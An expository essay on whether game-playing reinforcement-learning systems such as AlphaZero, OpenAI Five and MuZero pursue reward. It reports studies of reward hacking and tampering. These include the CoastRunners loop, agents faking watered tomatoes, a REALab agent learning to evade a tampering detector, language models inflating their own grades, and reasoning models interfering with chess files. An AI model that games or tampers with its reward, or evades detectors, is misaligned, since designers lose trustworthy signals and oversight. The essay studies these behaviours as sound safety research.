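The penalty for drifting away from human play depends on the agent's action probabilities and not on what happens in the game, so it is not strictly a reward. But it too could pull the agent away from the policy that wins most, and it may also have prevented some exploits. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map and target places outside its camera view more precisely than a human can. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the influence of human play. *Faynt* (2026) describes a more recent agent, for the fighting game Super Smash Bros.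 Melee, that combines self-play with the same kind of penalty.

The objectives in an earlier version of AlphaStar differed even more explicitly from simply winning. DeepMind gave each agent in the league its own objective, such as beating one particular rival, or beating a range of opponents while building more of a certain unit.

StarCraft also makes it hard to say which policy is better at the task. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Only about 200 of these involved main agents alone, and the rest included an exploiter. A reward for beating the league can therefore rank two policies differently from a reward for beating humans. All three systems trained against programs like themselves, so their rewards all differed to some extent from a reward for beating humans. The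 league reduced this difference by making the main agents face many styles of play.

AlphaZero was the only one of the three systems rewarded solely for the result of the game. Its designers didn't have to assign values to intermediate achievements, such as destroying a tower or playing a good opening.

### Giving up points in Go

AlphaZero's reward led to play that many people found odd. A Go player wins by having more points at the end, and strong humans tend to judge moves by how many points they gain. But AlphaZero earned +1 whether it won by half a point or by 50.

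*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) observes that programs trained this way choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by small margins. A program might give up points to remove a risk, which increases its chance of winning. Or several moves might all win almost certainly, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer the one that gains the most points. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that when the weaker player starts with extra stones, that player's lead can shrink steadily while their estimated chance of winning stays above 90%, until the lead is gone and the estimate suddenly collapses.

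The program was right to ignore the margin because its designers wanted wins, though giving up points can look to a spectator like carelessness or gaming the reward. It would be reward hacking if the designers had wanted the largest possible margin. The program's behavior followed the reward even where that conflicted with human ideas of good play. That alone doesn't make the program a reward-seeker, since a player that cared only about winning would give up the same points.

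Rewarding a program for its points margin rather than for winning would change which moves are best. Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.45. A risky move wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +5. A program rewarded for its margin would choose the risky move, even though that move loses 70% of the time.

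Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Leela Zero Score* by training an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo Zero to predict and maximize the final score difference on a small 9×9 board. After 1.4 million games of self-play, its best network played 15 games against one of the researchers, a strong amateur, and lost 14. Several times it had a clear advantage and failed to win. In balanced positions it overreached, trying to increase its lead instead of accepting a narrow win. It also stopped improving at a much lower level than a similar program trained on wins and losses. The researchers suggest that the score reward may have caused the overreaching. But they trained only one such program, and a score target may also make learning less stable, so the program's weakness may not be due entirely to maximizing score instead of wins.

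Other designers have mixed the two goals. KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gets +1 or −1 for the result plus a smaller amount for the score. The score bonus levels off for large margins, so the program has little reason to gamble on a huge win. KataGo needed a different reward from AlphaZero because its designer wanted it to be more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap.

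### When reward and task came apart

The CoastRunners boat, which circled for points instead of finishing its race, is an early example, from 2016, of a mismatch between reward and task. OpenAI reported that the agent had found a lagoon where it could knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players. Circling earned more reward than finishing the race, even though it was much worse racing. Potential-based shaping would have made this kind of loop worthless. DeepMind (2020) uses the case to show how intermediate rewards can change which policy is best.

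Three years later, OpenAI published experiments in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Hiders earned reward while they were out of sight, and seekers earned it when they could see a hider. Both sides learned to use boxes and ramps, and then to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them across the arena to get over the hiders' walls. Hiders got rid of ramps by forcing them out through the edge of the arena. The reward still measured who was hidden and who was found, but the simulation allowed moves that the designers had never intended.

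Both cases are reward hacking, and neither requires the agent to know anything about reward. Early in training, the boat hits a few targets by accident, and the update makes the steering that led there more likely. The boat then hits targets more often, and further updates favor tighter turns and better timing. After many rounds, the network steers in a circle when the lagoon appears on screen, without ever needing to represent the code that keeps score. The same process taught AlphaZero to play well. The boat went wrong because it was rewarded for hitting targets rather than for winning the race.

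### How the designers got a match

Board games come close to having good rewards built in, which is not true of all games. People settled the rules of chess and Go long before anyone wrote a program to play them, and the rules fit in a short piece of code that leaves little room for bugs.

Unlike a new simulation such as the hide-and-seek arena, Dota 2 and StarCraft II have had years of human players finding their loopholes, and their publishers have fixed many of them. Berner and colleagues note that Dota 2's game logic takes up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which its developers have worked on for over a decade. People outside the AI laboratories were therefore partly responsible for how well the reward matched the task in these games.

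The designers' choices also helped match the reward to what they wanted. The team behind AlphaStar limited it to 22 distinct actions every five seconds, because earlier StarCraft programs had relied on tens of thousands of actions a minute. StarCraft's rules allow a program to win through inhuman speed, but that was not the skill the team wanted to test. Berner and colleagues say they built OpenAI Five's reward once, at the start of the project, from what team members knew of the game, and later made only minor tweaks when the game changed. This suggests that they did not fix one exploit after another until training worked, although the reward's time factor and correction for kills look like repairs similar to AlphaStar's action limit. Other projects with less familiar tasks have had more trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for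 a range of environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Most importantly, games let designers detect a bad reward by counting wins separately. They would have noticed an agent that collected more and more gold while losing matches. Pasqualini and colleagues used the same safeguard when they trained their Go program on score but promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the old one. The famous programs are also a selected group, because a program whose reward matched winning poorly would never have beaten a champion.

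None of this makes premise 2 false for AlphaZero, since a reward can match the task whether the designers found it ready-made or had to develop it. But it limits where the premise is likely to hold. For many tasks given to language models, nobody has an independent count of successes to compare with the grader's scores, so a mismatch can go unnoticed through a lot of training.

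## Whether the agents could reach their own reward

Even a reward that correctly ranks every way of playing can fail if a player can edit the score. None of the three agents could do this, because their actions could not alter the process that computed and recorded their reward (premise 3).

### From a finished game to a training number

In chess, AlphaZero's network gives a probability to each of 4,672 moves, which cover every way a piece could travel from any square. The program discards those that are illegal in the current position. After the search picks one of the remaining moves, the rules code updates the board and checks whether the game is over. If it is, the code records the result z, which the training machines later compare with the network's forecast.

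For a game with moves m₁, …, mₙ, the whole path is

z = f(result(m₁, …, mₙ)),

where "result" applies the rules of chess and f turns a win, draw or loss into +1, 0 or −1. A move can change z only by changing who wins. No move has a side effect such as opening a file, and nothing else that the network computes reaches the record.

OpenAI Five's reward code counts gold, health and destroyed buildings as well as wins, so a hero can earn more reward without changing who wins. The reward therefore doesn't fully match the task, but this doesn't expose the reward channel, because the hero changes only the events that the code counts, not the code or its weights. The same is true of AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, which depend on what the agent builds.

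Dota 2 and StarCraft II are very large programs, though, and a bug might let an ordinary command affect something outside the game. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) mentions a precedent in some versions of Super Mario, where certain sequences of in-game actions make the machine run arbitrary code, which could in principle rewrite the score. The published accounts of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar describe nothing like this. But nobody has proved that Dota 2 and StarCraft II contain no such bug, so premise 3 is most secure for AlphaZero, because the code for the rules of its games is short.

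Part of the training signal does come from the network itself. OpenAI Five trained on fragments of play that usually ended before the match did, so the value network's forecast stood in for the rewards still to come. If the forecast was too high for some kind of position, actions that led there looked better than they were, and training reinforced them for a while. The real rewards in later fragments then lowered the forecast. This correction works only because the agent can't alter the real rewards.

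### Agents outside and inside their environment

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the agent and its environment as separate systems that exchange actions and observations but cannot reach each other's internal workings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption "dualistic" and points out that it fails in the real world, where the agent is a program on a computer that is itself part of the environment.

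AlphaZero also ran on physical chips, and computers in the same world stored its results in memory. It was outside its environment only in the sense that all it could do was choose a legal move.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, give a formal version of the difference. Let D be the feedback that the designers intend the agent to receive, such as the correct reward for its last action. The training procedure actually receives

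D̃ = c(S, K, D),

where S is the state of the environment, K is the action that the feedback is about, and c is a *corruption function*. In a standard game simulation, c simply returns D. The reward process lies inside the environment when c also depends on S, so that the agent can make D̃ differ from D by changing its surroundings. Suppose a camera counts the parcels that a robot has sorted. If the robot smears the lens and the camera starts counting shadows as parcels, D stays the same while D̃ goes up.

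Kumar and colleagues consider many practical uses of reinforcement learning safe in this respect, because engineers separate the agent's actions from the machinery that computes reward. Simulators isolate the reward from the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically away from the computers that score it. Kumar and colleagues compare this separation to computer security, where careful design can make interference much less likely.

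### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Everitt and Hutter separate reward tampering from *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in how the designers specified the reward, as the CoastRunners boat did. They then divide tampering by its target:

| Target | Everitt and Hutter's example | Counterpart in AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | An agent hacks the program that determines its reward | The rules code, which no move can edit |
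| The feedback that trains the reward function | An AI that runs a city submits residents' preferences to itself | None, because AlphaZero's reward is not learned |
| The inputs to the reward function | An agent glues a picture in front of its camera | The board in memory, which changes only through legal moves |

The last row shows a large difference between games and physical tasks. A robot's reward code has to rely on sensors, which can give false readings. Computer chess needs no sensor, because the rules code directly checks the board on which the game is played.

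A small puzzle in Everitt and Hutter's work illustrates tampering with the reward function. An agent pushes objects into a goal area on a grid that holds one diamond and three rocks, and at each step it receives

R = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond weight a starts at +1 and the rock weight b at −1. However, two squares on the grid control a and b, and stepping on either square flips the sign of its weight. An agent that leaves the signs alone can earn at most 1 per step. An agent that flips b and then brings in the one diamond and all three rocks earns 4 per step, but it scores 1 − 3 = −2 by the user's original formula.

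In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents on a version of this puzzle in which the agent changes the rules by pushing words around. A standard agent soon learned to change them so that rocks earned reward. The researchers also built an agent that judges each plan by the reward rule in force when it chooses. Judged that way, changing the rule gains nothing, so this agent left the words alone. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds.

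### Experiments that opened the channel

#### The tomato garden

Leike and colleagues built one of the first tests of this kind in 2017. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that *look* watered. One square holds a bucket, and while the agent stands on that square with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

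Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. The researchers classified this as reward gaming, although it fits Everitt and Hutter's later category of input tampering. The classification depends on whether what the agent sees counts as part of the reward process.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the same garden as a text grid, without training them on it. Over 50-step episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward but 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from the bucket.

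The prompts did not mention the goal, so it is hard to know what a model was trying to do. In another grid, a Qwen model seemed to accept being shut down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an item to collect. A model could walk to the bucket because of a similar mistake.

#### REALab

DeepMind researchers built REALab, a simulated 3D world, so that every reward would be recorded by objects the agent could move. A pair of blocks stores the reward as the distance between them. Whenever the agent earns a reward, the program moves one block to show the new value. The training procedure reads the value from the blocks, so the agent can change its own reward by pushing one.

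*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested agents there on a task with apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value in the blocks ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

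| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on the blocks' value | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Decoupled approval (policy-gradient version) | 6% | 13.7 |

The first two agents used the same basic learning algorithm and differed mainly in whether the reward they learned from could be moved. The 6% is a rough rate of accidental bumps, since the agent trained on the true reward had nothing to gain from touching the blocks. The 78% is less precise because it varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

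The agent in the third row faced a detector, a neural network trained to recognize tampering. When tested on a standard agent it had not seen, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

*Decoupled approval* still lets the agent move the blocks but changes how it learns from them. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and receives a score for how good the other would be in the long run. Suppose shoving a block adds 100 to the score the blocks hold. Ordinary training would credit the 100 to the shove, but decoupled approval credits it to the other action, which might be a step toward an apple. Because the two actions are drawn independently, the added 100 doesn't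 favor shoving over other actions when averaged over many steps.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds the same amount regardless of which action is being scored. So an exposed channel leads to tampering only if training also credits the tampering action with the extra reward.

#### Language models that grade themselves

A more recent experiment let language models set their own reward directly. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. ("Wireheading" is an older word for tampering with one's own reward, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains.) Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

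- **Control:** the model answers, and an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still comes from the outside measure.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is the reward.

A short calculation predicts the effect of the last condition. A model that always awards itself 1 receives a total reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the weight on each later round relative to the one before. If it instead grades itself honestly for one round, at an average of r < 1, then goes back to awarding itself 1, it receives r + γ/(1 − γ). The honest round lowers its total reward by 1 − r, however good or bad the answer is.

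In the summarizing task, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, Honest, where the grade did not affect the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. More than half of the inflation under Selfgrade was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, perhaps because a right answer is easier to recognize there.

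Inflating grades did not always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while overstating its grades. Both models are tiny by current standards and could tamper only by writing a higher number, so the experiment can't show how a stronger model would use a less obvious method.

### A move that writes "win"

Suppose an engineer gave AlphaZero the same way to reach its reward during training, by adding one entry to the move list. Choosing this entry immediately ends the game and writes "win" to the result record for the player who chose it. The engineers still want a program that wins at chess, and they don't count choosing this entry as winning.

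If the search's copy of the rules includes the entry, AlphaZero learns to play it almost immediately. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and an untrained network rates them and the new entry about equally. The search tries the entry within its first few dozen simulations and gets +1 right away. AlphaZero's formula then allocates more than 90% of the 800 simulations to the entry. White usually plays it, and the next updates train the network to prefer it. Soon nearly every game lasts one move, and the network sees too few positions to learn chess.

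The engineers would not see the problem in the average reward, which is always zero in self-play. They would have to look at the length of the games or test the program against Stockfish.

Suppose the search's copy of the rules treats the entry as a pass and continues the game, but the real game is always recorded as a win for the first player to use the entry. AlphaZero's network learns its moves from the search, so the false win does not directly reinforce the entry. The value network must first learn to predict the win. Random noise makes the players pass occasionally, and the positions just after the first pass are always labeled as wins for the side that passed. The value network can detect a recent pass because its input includes the seven previous positions as well as the current one. As it learns to predict a win for the side that passed, the search starts to choose the pass, and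 the network learns to copy the search.

Everitt and Hutter warn of this route in general terms. They say that an agent that learns to predict reward from experience will predict high reward for tampering once it has encountered tampering. OpenAI Five's training would lead to tampering more directly, because its updates reinforce the actions themselves.

Either way, the program has learned to tamper with its reward, but the network can do this without representing the result record. The updates only have to give one entry on its list a high probability, just as they would to teach it to recapture a queen. If the engineers then stopped training, removed the search and rewired the entry so that it wrote "loss", the network would go on choosing it because nothing in its input would have changed, whereas a reward-seeker that learned of the rewiring would stop.

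Reinforcement alone could explain the tampering in both REALab and the self-grading experiment. Africa and Ting's models may well have had some concept of a grade, since the prompt asked for one, but training that reinforces high grades would produce grade inflation whether or not a model gave them for the sake of reward.

A harder version of the thought experiment would separate the two better. Suppose the record changes only if a player makes ten particular moves in a row, each chosen from about 30 legal moves. A player that moves at random completes the sequence from a given starting point with probability 1/30¹⁰, or about 1 in 590 trillion. AlphaZero's chess training contained about 3.5 billion positions, so random play would have roughly one chance in 170,000 of finding the sequence. Ordinary training would almost certainly leave this channel unused even though it is available, but an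 agent that understood how the record worked could play the ten moves deliberately.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) reports a related effect in small grid worlds. The agents chose actions by tree search, and one tile set the reward to the largest number the software could handle, about 10¹⁶. Agents with limited computing power did not always find this tile, but those that could search far enough ahead used it consistently.

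### An explanation for the clean record, or a missing occasion

AlphaZero never tampered with its reward because it could only choose moves, which gave it no way to do so. Its behavior is therefore not evidence of restraint. Tampering is possible in chess when a model can also act on the computer that runs the game. In work by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), which Çağatan and Zhao cite, reasoning models with that access were asked to beat a chess engine and sometimes interfered with the game's files instead of playing.

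The experiments also suggest that agents need little training to learn tampering when the opportunity is easy to find. The tomato agents learned it within a million steps, REALab's standard agent within roughly 300 million, and the self-grading models within 500 rounds. OpenAI Five, by comparison, trained for about 10 trillion steps. The researchers designed the opportunities in these experiments to be easy to find and highly rewarding, so the numbers don't predict how soon an agent would find an obscure one. But they make it very likely that the game systems would have exploited an obvious one.

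The agents' lack of access to their own reward explains less about reward-seeking. An agent that cared about reward could still have formed, but it would have had one fewer way to benefit from caring about reward, and it would never have faced the situation in which its behavior would have shown that motive most clearly.

How long an agent can be kept from tampering with its reward also depends on what the agent can do. Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find ways around most defenses. This worry hardly applies to AlphaZero, since a more capable network could still choose only legal moves. It applies much more to agents with a wide range of actions. Kumar and colleagues note that when a single action can set off a long chain of smaller steps, tampering that looks complicated may take only one action.

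## Whether AlphaZero's search already pursues reward

Premise 4 is that the three systems did not become reward-seekers. This is hardest to defend for AlphaZero, because before every move it looks ahead and compares continuations by their predicted results, and its reward is also the result of the game. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, agree on most of how the program works but disagree about whether this means that AlphaZero optimizes reward.

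### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero builds a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. If the game has ended at that position, the rules code returns the actual result. Otherwise the network predicts the result and gives a probability for each possible next move. The program then includes the actual or predicted result in the running average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

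At each position s on the way down, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, P(s,a) is the network's probability for it, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total of these counts over all moves from that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives C as 1.25 plus a term that grows to only about 0.04 after 800 simulations.

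The first part of the formula favors moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. Since √N(s) grows without limit, the search eventually returns to every move that has a probability above zero. With unlimited simulations, its estimates converge to the *minimax value*, the result when both sides play perfectly:

V(s) = the result, if the game is over; otherwise the largest −V(s′) over all legal moves from s to s′.

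### A capture that loses

Suppose White can either capture a rook or move its king to safety. The network gives the capture a probability of 80% and the king move 20%. It forecasts +0.6 for White after the capture, then +0.5 and +0.4 for the next two positions, but Black then plays checkmate. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the line after the capture has only one move at each turn, that every simulation through the king move returns +0.1, that untried moves start with Q = 0, and that C stays at 1.25.

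The first simulation tries the capture, since the network prefers it. The next six go as follows:

| Simulation | Formula for the capture | Formula for the king move | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.25 | Capture | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.35 | Capture | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.43 | Capture | −1 (checkmate) |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Capture | −1 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.56 | King move | +0.1 |
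| 7 | 0.31 | 0.41 | King move | +0.1 |

By the 800th simulation, the search has tried the capture 29 times and the king move 771 times. The capture's average has fallen to −0.84 and would approach −1 with more visits. AlphaZero almost certainly moves its king, and the next updates push the network's probability for the capture from 80% toward 4%.

If the checkmate instead lies too deep for any simulation to reach, and every simulation through the capture returns +0.5, the search tries the capture in 784 of 800 simulations. Training then raises the probability that the network gives to this losing move. The network's forecast improves only after the program has played such positions in training and lost. The search rule and the reward are the same in both versions, but here the search acts on a guess instead of a true result.

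### Turner's case

Turner thinks people misunderstand what reward does. A training procedure uses reward to adjust a network, which Turner describes as "chiseling cognition" into it, but the finished network need not seek reward. A chess network might learn to protect its king because this led to wins, and keep the habit without any notion of reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an essay responding to Turner, quotes the thesis in two parts, a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal above other things, and a claim that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is.

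Turner accepts, as an exception, that a system optimizes reward if it searches through possible futures, scores them directly by reward, and gets most of its power from doing so. Turner denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because its search usually scores unfinished games with the network's forecast. On this view, the search pursues whatever the network learned to associate with past reward, which could be winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger.

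The size of chess supports Turner's description of the early game. With about 30 legal moves a turn, 800 simulations can't cover every continuation even two moves deep, counting both players' moves. Silver and colleagues report that in its matches AlphaZero had a minute for each move and examined 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million positions a move. That is enough to cover every continuation four moves deep, but not five, and a game lasts about 80 moves.

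AlphaZero follows promising lines much further than others, but which lines look promising depends largely on the network. If the network gives a strong move a probability of 0.1% while the favorite averages +0.1, the search runs about 6,000 simulations before it tries the strong move once. A training search of 800 simulations would miss the move unless the random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root led the search to it.

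### Branwen's case

Branwen replies that the network's forecasts are estimates of the reward rather than a competing goal. Training pushes each forecast toward the actual result, so a network that overvalues captured pieces is making an error, which the system can correct. Deeper search replaces forecasts with true results, as in the checkmate example, and further games improve the remaining forecasts. If the search could expand the whole game tree, every branch would end in a true result and the network's errors would no longer matter.

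Branwen therefore calls the network a cache, a store of answers that saves the program from working them out again. Adding a cache makes a program faster without changing what it computes.

Branwen also cites how such programs give up points for a safer win and take big risks when behind. But a player that cared only about winning would do the same, as the Go example showed earlier.

A different weakness of the convergence argument is that it describes a search nobody can run, since 30 choices at each of 80 moves make about 10¹¹⁸ possible games. Branwen answers that a system with limited knowledge still has the same target, even when it falls short.

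### How much the search contributes

One way to judge the dispute is to compare the system's strength with and without search. Liu and Wang give AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which used the same kind of search, a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. Top professionals are usually rated between 3,600 and 3,800. For a gap of 2,130 points, the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. The search therefore provides a large share of the playing strength, so it is hard to treat it as a minor addition to what the network learned.

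However, much of this gain could come from combining many forecasts rather than from reaching actual game results. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero averages the forecasts within each part of the search tree, so their errors tend to cancel out. The rating gap therefore doesn't show whether most of the system's power comes from searching "on reward" in Turner's sense.

A direct test would be to change the rules code that a trained AlphaZero's search uses, so that being checkmated counted as +1. Its play near the end of a game would change immediately. In the small tree above, for example, the fourth simulation would return +1 and the search would choose the capture. In the opening it would play almost as before, because the network's forecasts would still reflect the old rules. Branwen's description fits the moves that would change and Turner's fits the rest, so the share of moves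 that changed would show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on the result itself.

### Strong play without search, and mistakes with it

Two studies from 2026 test parts of the dispute. In one, Liu and Wang built QZero, a Go program that used no search in training or play. Its network estimates the eventual reward for each of 362 possible moves, and in matches the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It settled at 5 dan on an online platform, a strong amateur rank that Liu and Wang put at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They compare this with a rating of about 2,200 for an AlphaGo network, also playing without search.

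QZero shows that a program can learn to earn high reward in Go without ever searching a tree of future moves. When Liu and Wang tested it, it was far below AlphaZero's level but still improving, so its limit is unknown. It still ranks its moves by predicted reward, so it isn't an example of a program with nothing resembling reward inside it. That reward depends on the margin of victory as well as on winning. A win earns 5 plus a bonus of 2·log₁₀(1 + margin), so winning by half a point earns about 5.35 and winning by 50.5 points earns about 8.42. Liu and Wang added the bonus so that the program would keep competing for points in games that were already decided.

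In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) looked for the opposite case, a program that searches but still fails to get the best result. They trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for a computer to work out perfect play. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses.

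The programs ran 800 simulations a move, as AlphaZero did in training. In Connect Four, all 60 complete games contained mistakes, and 78.5% of moves matched the perfect solver's. The first mistake usually came within the first two moves. In one game, the program's opening move turned a winning position into a losing one. On positions reached by random play, only 33 of 56 moves matched the solver's.

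In Chomp, the programs also made mistakes in all 60 games on each of two rectangular boards. They matched the solver on 61% of scored moves on the 9×10 board and 47% on the 10×11 board. On square boards, where the first player can win by mirroring the opponent after a good opening move, the program matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games.

The study also found a problem with how training corrects forecasts. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that were lost with perfect play, the side that should have lost won because its opponent made a mistake. Training labels these positions as wins for that side. The value network therefore learns who tends to win between two flawed players, which can differ from the minimax value, the result of perfect play. Branwen is right that forecasts move toward actual results, but only a search that reaches the end of the game is guaranteed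 to correct this difference.

When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves as an extra training target, the program played perfectly in all 60 games on the 10×11 Chomp board and in 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four, its match rate rose to 85%, but it still played no perfect games. This suggests that the ordinary training signal was part of the problem, though Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search or network size to rule out other causes.

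We can infer little from these results about what AlphaZero would do with much more training. The Connect Four program learned from 14,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. The solver also ranks faster wins higher, so it marks a slower winning move as a mistake even though AlphaZero's reward is the same for both.

Mistakes alone also don't show that the program has a different goal. If it were pursuing something other than winning, such as filling certain columns, its errors should consistently favor that goal, and the study doesn't report such a pattern. The solver searches Connect Four to the end, so the complete search that Branwen describes is possible in that game, but AlphaZero falls well short of it with 800 simulations.

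### What no amount of search can find

Even if Branwen is entirely right, AlphaZero's search cannot consider anything outside the game. The minimax formula takes the largest value over *legal moves*, and the only true results in the tree come from the rules of the game. Altering the result record is not a legal move, and no position in the simulator contains the record. A search with a million times the computing power would examine more chess positions, and an unlimited one would play perfect chess, but neither would discover how to change its reward.

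The same limit applies to accidents outside the game. The tic-tac-toe agent described earlier won by crashing its opponent. If some chess position happened to crash Stockfish, AlphaZero's simulator would treat it as an ordinary position, so no amount of search alone would reveal the advantage. The value network could learn to favor that position if training recorded crashes as wins, just as it could learn to favor the falsely recorded pass in the earlier thought experiment.

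The search also uses its own copy of the game's result, rather than the reward recorded for training. If, after training, the engineers reversed only the code that records this reward, AlphaZero would keep playing to win.

A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* distinguishes maximizing something like the original reward *function* from maximizing the *number* that the reward code outputs. The commenter reads Turner as mainly denying that an AI will maximize the number, for example by rewriting its reward code to output the largest possible value. AlphaZero's search at most maximizes something like the reward function, so it is not a counterexample to that denial.

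### MuZero, which learns to predict reward

AlphaZero is limited because engineers gave it a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero, a successor that Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own. One part of its network turns what it observes into an internal state. Another takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the immediate reward. A third predicts the best moves and the value of the state. Training compares these predictions with what happened over five steps of real play. The internal state doesn't have to resemble the real game, as long as it leads to good predictions.

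For a simulation that looks l steps ahead, the search adds up the predicted rewards and the forecast at the end:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹r_l + γˡv,

where γ, which again gives later rewards less weight, is 0.997 in the Atari video games on which the researchers tested MuZero. It earned more than the previous best program in 42 of 57 of these games. It also matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

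MuZero's training for board games leaves out reward prediction. Its search always uses the network's forecast, even when the game is over, and can continue past a checkmate. The search therefore never uses the true result of a chess game. MuZero still plays as well as AlphaZero, which suggests that direct access to the result isn't essential to this level of play.

Branwen's convergence argument also needs changing for MuZero, because more search brings MuZero closer to the best play under its *learned* model, which may be wrong. In Go, the model was accurate enough that MuZero kept improving with searches 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think may be due to errors in the model. The Atari network also played well with just one simulation, perhaps because it had already learned most of what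 search could add. This fits Branwen's view of the network as a cache, though in Go the network alone captured much less of the benefit of search.

The Atari version comes closest of these systems to representing reward, because it predicts how many points each action will earn and uses those predictions to plan. But nothing in its training requires it to model the code that awards those points.

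MuZero's learned model also lacks the protection that AlphaZero's simulator provides. Suppose certain joystick movements corrupted the score counter, as in the Super Mario glitch mentioned earlier, and MuZero happened to make them during training. Its model could learn to predict a huge reward after those movements, and its search would then plan to make them. MuZero would be tampering with its reward deliberately, in the sense of planning for the result, but it might still not represent the counter as part of a process that trained it.

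### Three claims about pursuing reward

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims about a system as one. The first is that it chooses actions that lead to high reward. The second is that it searches explicitly over a function that equals the reward. The third is that it is a reward-seeker, meaning that it acts on a representation of the reward process itself.

| System | Chooses actions that lead to high reward | Searches over a function equal to the reward | Represents the reward process and acts for its sake |
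|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, where simulations reach the end of the game; elsewhere over a forecast | Not in its search; no sign in its play |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | No built-in search | No sign in its play |
| AlphaStar | Yes | No built-in search | No sign in its play |
| MuZero, board games | Yes | No, only over a forecast | Not in its search; no sign in its play |
| MuZero, Atari | In most games | Approximately, using predicted rewards | Predicts the amounts, with no sign of a model of the process |

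The last column is the least certain because a network could contain things its designers didn't build in. For example, OpenAI Five might have learned some form of planning inside its network. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out, and the next section covers what they found.

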